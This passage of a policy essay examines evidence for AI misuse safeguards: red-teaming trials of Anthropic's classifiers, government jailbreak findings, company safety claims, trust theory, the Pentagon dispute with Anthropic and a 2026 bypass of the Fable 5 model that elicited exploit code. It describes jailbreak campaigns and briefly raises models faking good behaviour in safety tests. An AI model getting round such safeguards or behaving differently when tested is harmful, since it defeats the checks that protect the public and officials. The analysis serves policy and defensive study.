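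Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the model and acknowledge that some are false, though they think a developer can choose cautious versions of all of them. The model assumes that no novice succeeds in under two weeks, that a fixed number of attempts is spread evenly over the year, and that each attempt is independent of the others. Independence is doubtful because one published jailbreak could help many attackers at once. The model also assumes that novices ask a guarded AI model for the same things in the same order as an unguarded one, and that they gain nothing from extra answers beyond a fixed number per day. Finally, it assumes that an AI model affects the risk only by changing how much time an attack takes, which leaves out anyone who would never have tried without the AI model's encouragement.

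New jailbreaks appear after release, so the hypothetical developer keeps its red team working and promises to fix any dangerous weakness within a month. To see if a month is fast enough, the paper simulates a sudden, complete failure of the safeguards. With the example settings, risk takes three months to cross the limit. The paper calls this a toy model with highly uncertain inputs and concedes that a month would be far too slow if an attacker could do serious harm within days.

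The safety case also depends on a claim about misalignment, that the model behaves the same way in tests as in ordinary use. In 2025 a developer could argue that models did not seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to get through safety testing. A developer making the same argument later would need new evidence.

The main advantage of this approach for an official may be that it makes disagreements specific. Someone who thinks *a* is too low can raise it and see if the conclusion still holds. Anthropic's verbal argument is harder to check this way, though it may better reflect how little anyone knows.

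### What the tests have found

The best-documented results concern Constitutional Classifiers, which Anthropic trains on artificial conversations generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and about 183 actively took part. They were given ten CBRN questions and could earn up to $15,000 by getting Claude to answer them all. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

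None of the 113 reports the testers submitted met that standard on all ten questions. The researchers estimated the testers' total effort at 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417, and reported it as "over 3,000". The estimate may be too high because it relies partly on the testers' own accounts of their hours.

The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic to Claude, which would have made it useless as a product. An improved version raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations and stopped 95% of automated jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for Claude without classifiers. But this version covered only chemical weapons, and the human red-teamers had spent their thousands of hours attacking only the prototype.

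The system did less well in the public trial that followed in February 2025. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the announcement that accompanied the research, 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours trying to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. The system held out for five days, but in the last two days of the trial four participants got through all eight questions. Anthropic judged one of their methods to be a universal jailbreak. The company later estimated that the four had needed 50 hours on average, and at least 33 hours each.

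In some ways the trial was easier for attackers than real life would be. They learned immediately from an automatic grader whether an answer was good enough, and Anthropic did not repair the classifiers during the week. But all 339 participants got past the classifiers on the first question. How much that matters depends on whether a novice needs dozens of good answers, as Anthropic claims, or only a few.

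By January 2026 Anthropic had a system that was cheaper to run and apparently stronger. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports an estimated 1,736 hours of red-teaming against it, again on CBRN questions as a whole rather than biology alone. In about 198,000 attempts, testers found one "high-risk vulnerability", meaning an attack that got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of the eight questions. Nobody got all eight. When the researchers ran the system silently on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, it flagged 0.05% of requests. Some of those requests may have been dangerous, so the false refusal rate was at most 0.05%. That rate is an average over all users, and biologists and chemists are likely to be refused far more often than everyone else.

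The paper compares this with an older system, in which testers found 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts. The new rate is less than a third of the old one, but it rests on a single discovery. If the new system were no better than the old, testers would make about 3.7 discoveries in 198,000 attempts on average, and about 12% of the time they would make one or none by chance. Anthropic also changed the questions and the rewards during the series of tests. The count alone doesn't establish an improvement, though one is plausible because the researchers designed the new system to fix weaknesses they had found in the old one.

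Government testers have found the same general trend. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, published in December 2025, states that the time the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next, a roughly 40-fold increase. The institute's underlying study, *Frontier AI Trends Report*, limits this finding to the best-protected models and certain kinds of harmful request. UK AISI still got past the safeguards of every system it tested. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, the institute attributed most of the variation between systems to how much effort each company had put in.

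In February 2026 the AI Security Institute announced an automated method that produces universal jailbreaks against even the best-defended systems. Three months later, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that the institute's red team had needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot. The comparable figure in Anthropic's public trial was 33 hours or more, but this doesn't show that Anthropic's safeguards are five times as strong, because the two tests covered different subjects and the institute's professionals are probably faster than most people who enter a public contest.

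### What four companies claimed in 2025

Until spring 2025, leading developers mostly argued that their models were safe because they lacked dangerous abilities. By August, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had all said that their strongest models might give real help to someone making a biological weapon, so safety now depended on the safeguards. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a review by the independent watchdog site AI Lab Watch, examined the evidence each company had published for its safeguards.

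The review found two companies' evidence on misuse through their own services reasonable. OpenAI and especially Anthropic had outlined a sensible plan based on classifiers and given decent evidence that it was fairly robust, though neither had made a complete safety case. The reviewer could not tell whether even these companies' safeguards were always switched on.

Google DeepMind used classifiers but did not report whether they blocked harmful answers, or how well. xAI mentioned "filters" without explaining what they were, and said its model answered at most 1% of harmful requests even without them. The reviewer doubted this figure because the model had answered a direct question about making a nerve agent, though xAI might have meant its safeguards to cover only a narrower set of dangers.

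The reviewer judged claims about protecting the weights less favorably. Anthropic's claim would have been adequate if true, but the company had narrowed its security standard shortly before it took effect, so that it no longer covered many insiders with access to the weights. OpenAI gave no real detail. The reviewer believed Google DeepMind's modest claim but thought that level of security was too low for the danger. The reviewer considered xAI's claim very implausible.

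This was the judgment of one critic, who thought misuse was a smaller problem than theft or misalignment. Still, the review is useful evidence on whether developers can show that their safeguards work. Four companies made roughly the same claim within about three months, and an informed outsider could properly assess it for only two of them. Google DeepMind and xAI could have published more, using methods that already existed. UK AISI had published its five steps in February, and Anthropic had shown in May how much a company could disclose.

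### Where the evidence runs out

Using the published tests, a developer can show that skilled people needed tens of hours to defeat its safeguards under stated conditions, but it can't yet show how much this reduces the chance of an attack.

One reason is that nobody can run the whole experiment. RAND, an American research organisation, published an interview with Steph Guerra, a molecular biologist who leads its work on AI and biotechnology. Guerra points out that getting information from a model is an early step, and that an attacker still has to obtain materials, make and test the biological agent, and release it. Researchers can study some of these steps, but Guerra says testing the risk from beginning to end is "really hard".

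They therefore rely on substitutes, such as scoring how much an answer shares with an unguarded model's answer. Sharma and colleagues found that this scoring did not reliably distinguish harmless background knowledge from usable instructions. They thought many of the high-scoring answers in their trial were much less helpful than their scores suggested, so in this respect the test may have made the safeguards look weaker than they were.

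A test can also make a safeguard look stronger than it is, because it covers only the attackers who took part. Before its newest system, Anthropic tested a version in which participants in its rewards programme found no universal jailbreak. Cunningham and colleagues disclose in a footnote that experts outside the programme then found some, with considerable effort and automated tools. If Anthropic had tested only through the programme, it could have honestly reported a misleading result to officials.

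Clymer and colleagues try to reduce this problem by requiring a red team with more skill than the novices it stands in for and no financial stake in the developer. This is sensible when the attackers are novices, but it can't show how well the safeguards would hold up against a government. Guerra thinks model safeguards might stop a lone attacker but would not slow a sophisticated state weapons programme.

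Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, pose the hardest problem. Guerra's team at RAND tested several and found them about as capable as the leading closed models. Removing their safeguards was "pretty trivial and low-cost". Guerra warns that closed models aren't tamper-proof either, but their developers can at least repair a classifier or ban an account. Few developers of open-weight models seem to adapt their tests to the added risk. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez et al., 2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between January 2025 and April 2026. Only one was evaluated using all four practices the paper proposes, and most were evaluated using none of them.

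Open-weight models also complicate the proof for other developers, because a developer measuring uplift has to choose what to compare its model with. In the safety case by Clymer and colleagues, the comparison is with a world in which the developer does not release its model. If an open model with no working safeguards already offers the same help, attackers have that help whether or not the new model is released. In the example above, the expected damage without the new model would then be $1.22 billion instead of $80 million. The new model would add nothing to that damage, so it would pass the test even with no safeguards.

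Anthropic avoided this by measuring harm against a world in which attackers have only the kinds of tools available in 2023. That keeps the standard from falling whenever a competitor makes a careless release. But it may credit a safeguard with preventing harm that an attacker could cause anyway with a free download. An official who reads that a model "adds little risk" needs to know which comparison the developer used, and neither one will answer all of the official's questions.

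### Whether it works and whether someone followed the rules

When a result is hard to measure, it is easier to check whether people followed a procedure. The accounting scholar Michael Power described this in *The Audit Society* (1997), a study of how auditing spread through British public life. Auditors often can't judge the quality of a hospital's or university's work directly, so they examine the organisation's internal controls. Organisations respond by producing the records that auditors look for. The audit can then reassure everyone while revealing little about the patients or students.

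Anthropic's own documents contain both kinds of evidence. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) lists the company's security certificates and reports that 5.2% of its employees worked on security or something close to it, near the bottom of the 5–10% range its policy called for. A table matches each requirement with the measures Anthropic took, though the entry for understanding the threat is just "Expert engagements". This evidence helps show that Anthropic did what it had promised. The public trial provided evidence about a safeguard itself, though an earlier version than the one Anthropic deployed: the fastest successful attacker needed 33 hours.

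In the first red-teaming programme, one participant seemed to have found a universal jailbreak. The classifier had correctly flagged the harmful answers, but a mistake in the surrounding software let the model keep sending text for a short while afterwards. Anthropic learned of the fault because someone attacked the whole system, whereas an auditor with a checklist would have found a classifier installed and working as designed.

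Red-teaming tests one version of a safeguard during one period, so a developer still needs procedural evidence, such as records and inspections, to show that it kept the safeguard running afterwards and applied it wherever it sold the model. The safety case by Clymer and colleagues also depends on such evidence, since one of its main claims is that the safeguards will stay in place for as long as the model is in use.

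The danger is that officials will settle for procedural proof, because far more of them are equipped to check it. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), who assessed the safety frameworks of twelve AI companies, observe that new laws increasingly build these company-written frameworks into their reporting requirements. An ordinary regulator could establish from documents alone that a developer had skipped a promised review. But finding out whether the developer's classifier fails after six hours of attack or after fifty requires skilled attackers, access to the system, and someone who can recognise a dangerous answer.

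## What kinds of trust a safeguard can earn, and from whom

Suppose an official has studied the red-team results and accepts that a developer's weapons classifier works. That gives the official a reason to rely on the classifier. It may also be a reason to trust the company, depending on what the official would be trusting the company to do.

### Competence, motives and accountability

The standard academic account of trust in organisations is *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (1995), by the management scholars Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman. They define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, whether or not one can monitor or control that party. It depends on how the truster judges the other party's ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is competence in a particular field. Benevolence is goodwill towards the truster, beyond any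 profit motive. Integrity means keeping to principles the truster finds acceptable, so an official who rejects a firm's principles will not credit the firm with integrity for keeping to them.

A working weapons classifier is good evidence of its developer's ability in one field. It is weaker evidence of motives, because a company might build the same classifier out of concern for the public, fear of lawsuits or hope of a government contract.

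Willingness to be held to account fits awkwardly with the 1995 definition of trust. An official who can inspect a safeguard, and punish the company if it fails, is less vulnerable and so needs less trust. This is a problem for the political argument that misuse safeguards earn trust because officials can check them, since checking is partly a substitute for trust. A developer that wants officials to believe its later claims about dangers they can't check will need more than a record of passing inspections.

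The philosopher Onora O'Neill argued in her 2002 Reith Lectures, *A Question of Trust*, that more trust is a poor goal, since people also trust swindlers. Someone is trustworthy if they are competent, honest and reliable. Trust is how other people respond, and they can mistakenly doubt a careful developer or believe a careless one. O'Neill later gave the example of a shop that takes back unwanted socks without asking questions. Customers have good reason to trust the shop because it has made itself vulnerable to them. An AI developer could make itself vulnerable too, by letting outsiders publish unflattering test results or by agreeing to a penalty if its classifier fails.

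### Deference and access

An official who defers to a firm leaves a decision to it. The US Federal Aviation Administration does this when it lets aircraft makers' own employees certify parts of a design. Similarly, a government might accept an AI developer's word that a jailbreak is minor. An official who only gives a firm access takes its calls and listens to its briefings, but still makes the decision.

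Most of the evidence that safeguards have earned developers any trust in Washington shows that government testers have access to developers' models. NIST's May 2026 announcement *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations of AI models, some of them unreleased. Developers frequently give CAISI versions with the safeguards weakened or removed, so that testers can see what the models can do. This is a sensible way to measure danger, but testers who do this aren't relying on the safeguards.

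A company also doesn't seem to need good safeguards to get such an agreement. The announcement added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to CAISI's partners, even though xAI's public account of its weapons safeguards in 2025 had been among the least detailed in the industry. A simpler explanation is that CAISI wants to test powerful models, whoever makes them.

Access can also fail to protect a developer. Before the Commerce Department's June 2026 export-control order, officials had spent hours "begging" Anthropic to work with them, according to a White House official quoted in Politico and cited by the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank.

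### Safeguards as costly signals

Officials can't observe a company's motives, but they can see what it is willing to pay for. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) analyses a similar problem. Employers can't see how able an applicant is, but a degree can be evidence of ability if less able people find that getting one is not worth the money and effort. Likewise, a safeguard distinguishes a careful developer from a careless one only if the careless one would not pay for it.

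Suppose, with invented figures, that the government's trust is worth $30 million to any developer, perhaps through contracts and quicker reviews. A careful developer also puts a value of $20 million on preventing the harm its safeguard stops, while a careless one puts no value on this.

| Cost of the safeguard | Careful developer's net gain | Careless developer's net gain | Who builds it |
|---|---|---|---|
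| $25 million | $25 million | $5 million | Both |
| $40 million | $10 million | –$10 million | Only the careful one |
| $60 million | –$10 million | –$30 million | Neither |

An official can infer something about a developer's motives only at the middle price. Even then, the inference fails if trust becomes more valuable. If trust is worth $50 million instead of $30 million, a careless developer gains $10 million by building the $40 million safeguard, so careful and careless developers both build it.

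A careless developer might also build a sham for $10 million that looks the same from outside. If nobody ever finds out, it gains $20 million. Now suppose inspectors catch a sham with probability *q*, and a developer they catch gets no trust and pays a $40 million fine. Its expected gain, in millions of dollars, is

*30(1 − q) − 40q − 10 = 20 − 70q*

This is negative once *q* exceeds about 29%. Inspection can therefore keep a signal honest even when the safeguard itself is cheap to imitate.

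Real safeguards have several drawbacks for a developer, and some are better evidence of its motives than others. The most visible is refusing legitimate requests. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public-health agency, was using the standard commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in Anthropic's later dispute with the Pentagon, records that the company worked with the government to fix this. A developer that cared only about sales might well have loosened its filters for everyone, so refusals of this kind are some evidence of motives.

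Anthropic's newer classifiers are cheaper to run and seldom block ordinary requests. That is good for users, but it makes the classifiers weaker evidence that a developer is careful, because a careless competitor could afford them too.

Longer data retention is an even less reliable signal. A developer that monitors accounts over several weeks has to keep the conversations, so it could lose business from law firms and hospitals, which may prefer a supplier that deletes them. A careless developer could lose the same customers, but it might also want the stored conversations for training its next model. In that case retention would cost the careless developer less than the careful one, and a signal is reliable only if it costs the careless developer more.

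Publishing one's own failures is probably more informative. Anthropic disclosed that four people had beaten its classifiers in the 2025 public trial. A company that didn't intend to fix such weaknesses would have had more to lose by disclosing them.

### Brundage's case for credible signals

In *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, written before the November 2024 US election, the policy researcher Miles Brundage argues that developers and governments urgently need better ways to show that they are not a serious danger to others. Without them, each will suspect its rivals of cutting corners and be tempted to do the same. A developer that knew its competitors were being careful would be freer to be careful itself.

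Under Brundage's high standard for "benign", outsiders should be highly confident that a developer won't cause a catastrophe by accident, help someone else cause one, or let thieves take technology they could use to cause one. They should also be confident that its statements about risks and about how people use its products are complete and accurate. The developer must not be planning deliberate harm, and any change in its plans should be visible early enough for others to respond. Misuse safeguards mainly address the risk of helping someone else cause a catastrophe, but evidence about them can also support a developer's claim to have described its risks accurately.

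Brundage attributes the difficulty to AI's many uses and to the risk that the information outsiders need could expose trade secrets, private data or security weaknesses. Companies can mislead regulators even about simpler products. Brundage gives the example of Volkswagen, which rigged its cars to pass official emissions tests.

When Brundage wrote, nobody had settled what information would be enough, or how much doubt an observer should tolerate. Neutral auditors could confirm a developer's claims without revealing all the evidence. Anthropic and OpenAI moved towards this idea in late 2026 by placing outside evaluators inside their companies. Governments would also need to track large computing projects, since a company or a military could otherwise run a benign project in public and a dangerous one in secret.

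Brundage's most distinctive proposal is a global system of rewards for whistleblowers who expose false claims, modelled on the bounties the US Securities and Exchange Commission pays for reports of financial fraud. An employee might know, for instance, that the company had given auditors a different model from the one it was selling. In the example above, rewards would raise *q*, the chance of catching a sham. Brundage admits that they could also encourage people to leak secrets or invent wrongdoing.

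Brundage also wants high-profile trials of the whole approach. The precedent is the Joint Verification Experiment, in which American and Soviet scientists tested whether each side could detect the other's underground nuclear explosions. None of AI companies' pre-release testing had come close to Brundage's standard.

A convincing signal may require a developer to restrict its own options, and some of the parties involved may find that unacceptable. This is one of Brundage's caveats, and it proved especially relevant to Anthropic.

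### The Pentagon and the Commerce Department

In March 2026 the Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label it normally reserves for companies tied to foreign adversaries. The Commerce Department still kept its 2024 agreement to test Anthropic's models. By May it had renegotiated that agreement, along with a similar one with OpenAI, to reflect the administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*.

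The Pentagon had earlier placed considerable trust in Anthropic. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the department had granted the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 had awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million. National-security users had their own model, Claude Gov, with looser rules than the public version, but the terms still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

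In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its remaining restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for such warfare and that surveillance law did not account for what AI makes possible. He accepted that the military should make military decisions and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

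In February 2026 the Pentagon's spokesperson said the department had no interest in the two uses Anthropic had ruled out, mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. The Pentagon objected to a supplier setting limits stricter than the law. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, wrote in a memo that the military would be operating "a black box controlled by a hostile party", and that this party might change the model's behaviour during a war.

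On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. The company refused, and on 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth announced the designation the same day and made it official on 3 March. The National Nuclear Security Administration, Anthropic's partner on the nuclear classifier, sent the company stop-work orders. Offices in the Commerce Department removed Anthropic's products from their systems, even though another part of the department had the testing agreement.

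Some officials still sought to work with Anthropic. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. In April senior White House officials discussed working with the company on its Mythos model. Michael told CNBC in May that Mythos was "a separate national security moment" because of its hacking-related abilities, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). These officials seem to have wanted Mythos for its capabilities, whatever they thought of Anthropic's safeguards.

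Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts on 9 March, because Hegseth had relied on two statutes. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March and ruled for the company on most of its claims on 27 August. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. The only remaining reason for singling out Anthropic was that officials did not trust it. Lin held that the statute covered covert sabotage, and that a company does not become a saboteur by openly insisting on contract terms. Lin also found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public.

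The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, reached the opposite result on 25 September, by two votes to one. The other statute also covers a supplier that might "otherwise manipulate" its product, and the majority held that this does not require malice. It was enough that Anthropic trained the model and could supply altered updates, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. The majority also counted Anthropic's past refusals of government tasks against it, although the company had since resolved them. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* reports her view that the law does not treat "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply-chain risk.

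On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later the court had not decided, though Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) thought it would probably agree. While the September ruling stands, the Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in Pentagon work, but other agencies may still use it.

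Anthropic's refusal was a very costly signal that it cared how the military used its model. The company estimated that the government's measures could cost it several billion dollars in 2026 revenue if they remained in force, a risk an indifferent developer would hardly have taken. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the D.C. Circuit majority had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's "noble intentions", but held that the legal test was what the company did, whatever its reasons. A customer that rejects a supplier's principles has reason to expect more refusals once it knows the supplier sincerely holds them.

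Better weapons safeguards would not have helped much here, because they are meant to stop terrorists from getting useful answers from Claude, and the Pentagon's fear was that its own staff wouldn't get them. Better safeguards might even have hurt, because a developer that proves it can make its model refuse requests also shows that it could make the model refuse the government's requests. The D.C. Circuit majority relied on Anthropic's admission that it "encodes restrictions into Claude" to prevent certain tasks, which is also a fair description of refusal training.

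However, the dispute is imperfect evidence about safeguards. Claude Gov's monitoring could not block anything, and Anthropic could not see the risk scores it recorded. If Lin is right that officials were retaliating for criticism, they might have acted the same way regardless of the safeguards. The D.C. Circuit found no causal link between the criticism and the officials' actions, which it attributed to the failed negotiations.

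Other people with security experience viewed Anthropic's limits favourably. *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* (Foretek, 2026) reports that former CIA director Leon Panetta and other former officials, along with a group of Catholic theologians, supported a rehearing in October.

### The public

Weapons safeguards address a worry Americans already have. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a September 2026 poll of 2,051 adults in which most respondents feared that AI models would harm people on their own, and even more feared that people would use AI to harm others. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found the same pattern later that month.

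Yet years of building and publicising safeguards had not won companies much public confidence. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* describes a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 73% worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm. In a consultancy's survey of 1,566 registered voters, Veleonis' *America's AI Leaders Built the Case for Scale Before Earning Public Trust* (2026), some 59% chose none of eight technology companies or were unsure when asked which they trusted most to develop AI responsibly. Google came first with 10%. None of these polls measured whether people knew about weapons safeguards, so they can't show how opinion would change if more people did.

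Experience with other technologies suggests that more evidence would not be enough to earn public trust. IPS Journal's *Tech's own goal* reports that by 2014 only 37% of Americans thought genetically modified foods were safe, compared with about 88% of surveyed scientists. Most people can't evaluate the research themselves, so they judge the institutions that develop and regulate a technology. A classifier's block rate will probably do little to reassure someone who can't check it and doubts the company that reports it.

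An independent examiner could help, and 86% of Quinnipiac poll respondents supported independent safety standards for AI companies. But the examiner would also need the public's trust, and 83% of voters in the Veleonis survey did not trust Congress to regulate AI responsibly. The government's confidential tests of new models can reassure only the officials who see the results.

### State attorneys general

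State attorneys general enforce consumer-protection law, so they ask whether a company misled its customers or sold them something unsafe. Eight of them sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, following a suit by Florida in June, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, particularly for children, when it was not. The complaints describe a chatbot that encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted suicide and violence or failed to discourage them. OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states. (California's separate suit in November concerned a break-in by OpenAI's agents.)

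A weapons safeguard is almost no defence to these claims. A classifier trained to recognise questions about nerve agents won't detect that a teenager is becoming suicidal, and its success rate is irrelevant to what OpenAI told parents. Weapons safeguards are most relevant to the allegations about violence, since a company that monitors accounts for people planning a mass attack could also look for someone planning to attack one person.

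The safeguards could also strengthen the case against the company. American product-liability cases often depend on whether the maker could reasonably have used a safer design. A lawyer for an injured user could point out that OpenAI already screens conversations for signs of weapons-making, and ask why it did not screen as carefully for a user in danger.

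## The Fable 5 shutdown of June 2026

US officials helped attack the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5 model before its release, and neither they nor any other tester found a universal jailbreak. Three days after the release, the Commerce Department issued an order that took the model offline worldwide. The episode is the most direct test of whether a developer earns trust by showing officials that its safeguards work.

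### From release to order

On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Mythos 5 could find and exploit software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Anthropic gave it fewer safeguards and offered it only to partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for organisations that use the model to defend their systems. Fable 5 was available to everyone, and only its safeguards kept the public from using Mythos 5's hacking abilities.

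Anthropic had put unusual effort into Fable 5's safeguards. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on them in the month before launch. The company also set its classifiers to block many probably harmless requests so that fewer harmful ones would get through. It calls this a "safety margin", and Fable 5's was much larger than any earlier model's. According to *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026), the US government, UK AISI, private organisations and Anthropic's own teams spent thousands of hours in total attacking the safeguards. Anthropic had warned at launch that narrow jailbreaks would exist and that someone would probably find a universal one eventually.

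Within days, Amazon researchers found a way of prompting Fable 5 that got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

Amazon has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the findings to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act* reports that senior officials spent the next day trying to get Anthropic to take Fable 5 down voluntarily. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was fairly simple and that people could easily get the same results from other models. Fortune (2026) reports that the officials were not persuaded and maintained that the bypass gave access to dangerous hacking abilities.

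Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. It required a licence before any foreign national could use either model, and reportedly gave Anthropic as little as 90 minutes to comply, as the Atlantic Council notes. Anthropic could not check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, including foreign governments. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) points out that Anthropic had offered Mythos to the European Union only days earlier, after weeks of negotiation.

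### Two accounts of the bypass

David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, gave the administration's side in a post the next day. He wrote that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a way through the guardrails that separate Fable 5 from Mythos's unrestricted abilities. Sacks said officials asked Amodei to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and imposed the controls "reluctantly" when he refused, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). Rozenshtein quotes Sacks as saying that the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon".

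Sacks also accused Anthropic of inconsistency, because the company had lobbied for Mythos to be regulated as a cyberweapon. The charge has some force, since a developer that describes its model to officials as a weapon should not be surprised if they treat a flaw in its safeguards as a failure to secure that weapon.

Anthropic argued that the bypass gave attackers nothing new. It tested other models on the same tasks and found that many less capable ones, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. Every model it tested, even Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, could write the same demonstration of how to exploit one of the flaws. The company concluded that the bypass had unlocked only routine defensive work, which its classifiers had been blocking as a safety margin.

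Katie Moussouris, a specialist in reporting software flaws who sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request. Moussouris writes in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the researchers had used software with published flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Moussouris considered the model's work defensive and thought it should never have led to an export control. Nearly 150 security leaders signed a letter asking the government to reverse its decision, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). But the signatories Moussouris knew of had not read the report, so the letter is better evidence of how much defenders valued the models than of how dangerous the bypass was.

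Anthropic's comparison is the best public evidence on that question, and anyone with the report and access to the models could repeat it. However, it covers only what the bypass produced in Amazon's tests. Because the researchers already knew about those flaws, the comparison can't show whether the same technique would have uncovered a flaw that no other model could find, which would have made Fable 5 unusually dangerous. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, though it had an obvious interest in saying so. Until the government publishes a test showing otherwise, Anthropic's account is better supported than the government's.

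Officials also gave reasons that had little to do with the bypass. In the letter, Lutnick cited the risk that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Tom's Hardware relays a report that the White House suspected a China-linked group had already accessed Mythos. Anthropic replied that officials had not raised this when they discussed the jailbreak. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that another official wanted the model locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, perhaps in a few weeks.

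A better classifier would address Sacks's complaint, but it would not take Mythos away from a foreign group that already had it or repair any government computers.

### The settlement

On 26 June, Lutnick let more than 100 US companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again. In a letter quoted by Reddie, he determined that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for these trusted partners. On 30 June, he withdrew the controls on both models. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes him citing an evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the models. Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

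The technical part of the settlement was a new classifier, which Anthropic trained while working with the government. It blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. In the remaining cases, Anthropic says, the model may provide some information, but not enough detail to help an attacker. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, though Anthropic did not say how many more. Moussouris had predicted that any fix would make the model less useful to defenders, and the extra false alarms suggest that this was at least partly right.

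When the new classifier blocks a request, Anthropic tells the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8. Anthropic says Opus 4.8 could find the same flaws as Fable 5 and write the same demonstration, so a blocked user may get much the same help from the older model. This is reasonable if the purpose is to withhold only the abilities unique to Fable 5. But the fix may have changed very little about what an attacker could get from Anthropic.

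CAISI examined both the old and the new safeguards, and Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers agreed both were "extraordinarily strong". This judgment is public only because Anthropic repeated it, since officials had reportedly told CAISI in early June to stop publishing its evaluations of models, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) credits CAISI with verifying the 99% figure, but Anthropic claimed only that CAISI agreed the safeguards were strong.

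CAISI's praise for the old safeguards is awkward for the government, because their failure had supposedly justified the order. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. Asked whether the bureau had done its own analysis, Kessler said that this was the job of another part of the department and named CAISI, according to S&P Global (2026). No CAISI findings on the bypass from before 12 June have been published, so the department may have acted before its own experts had reported.

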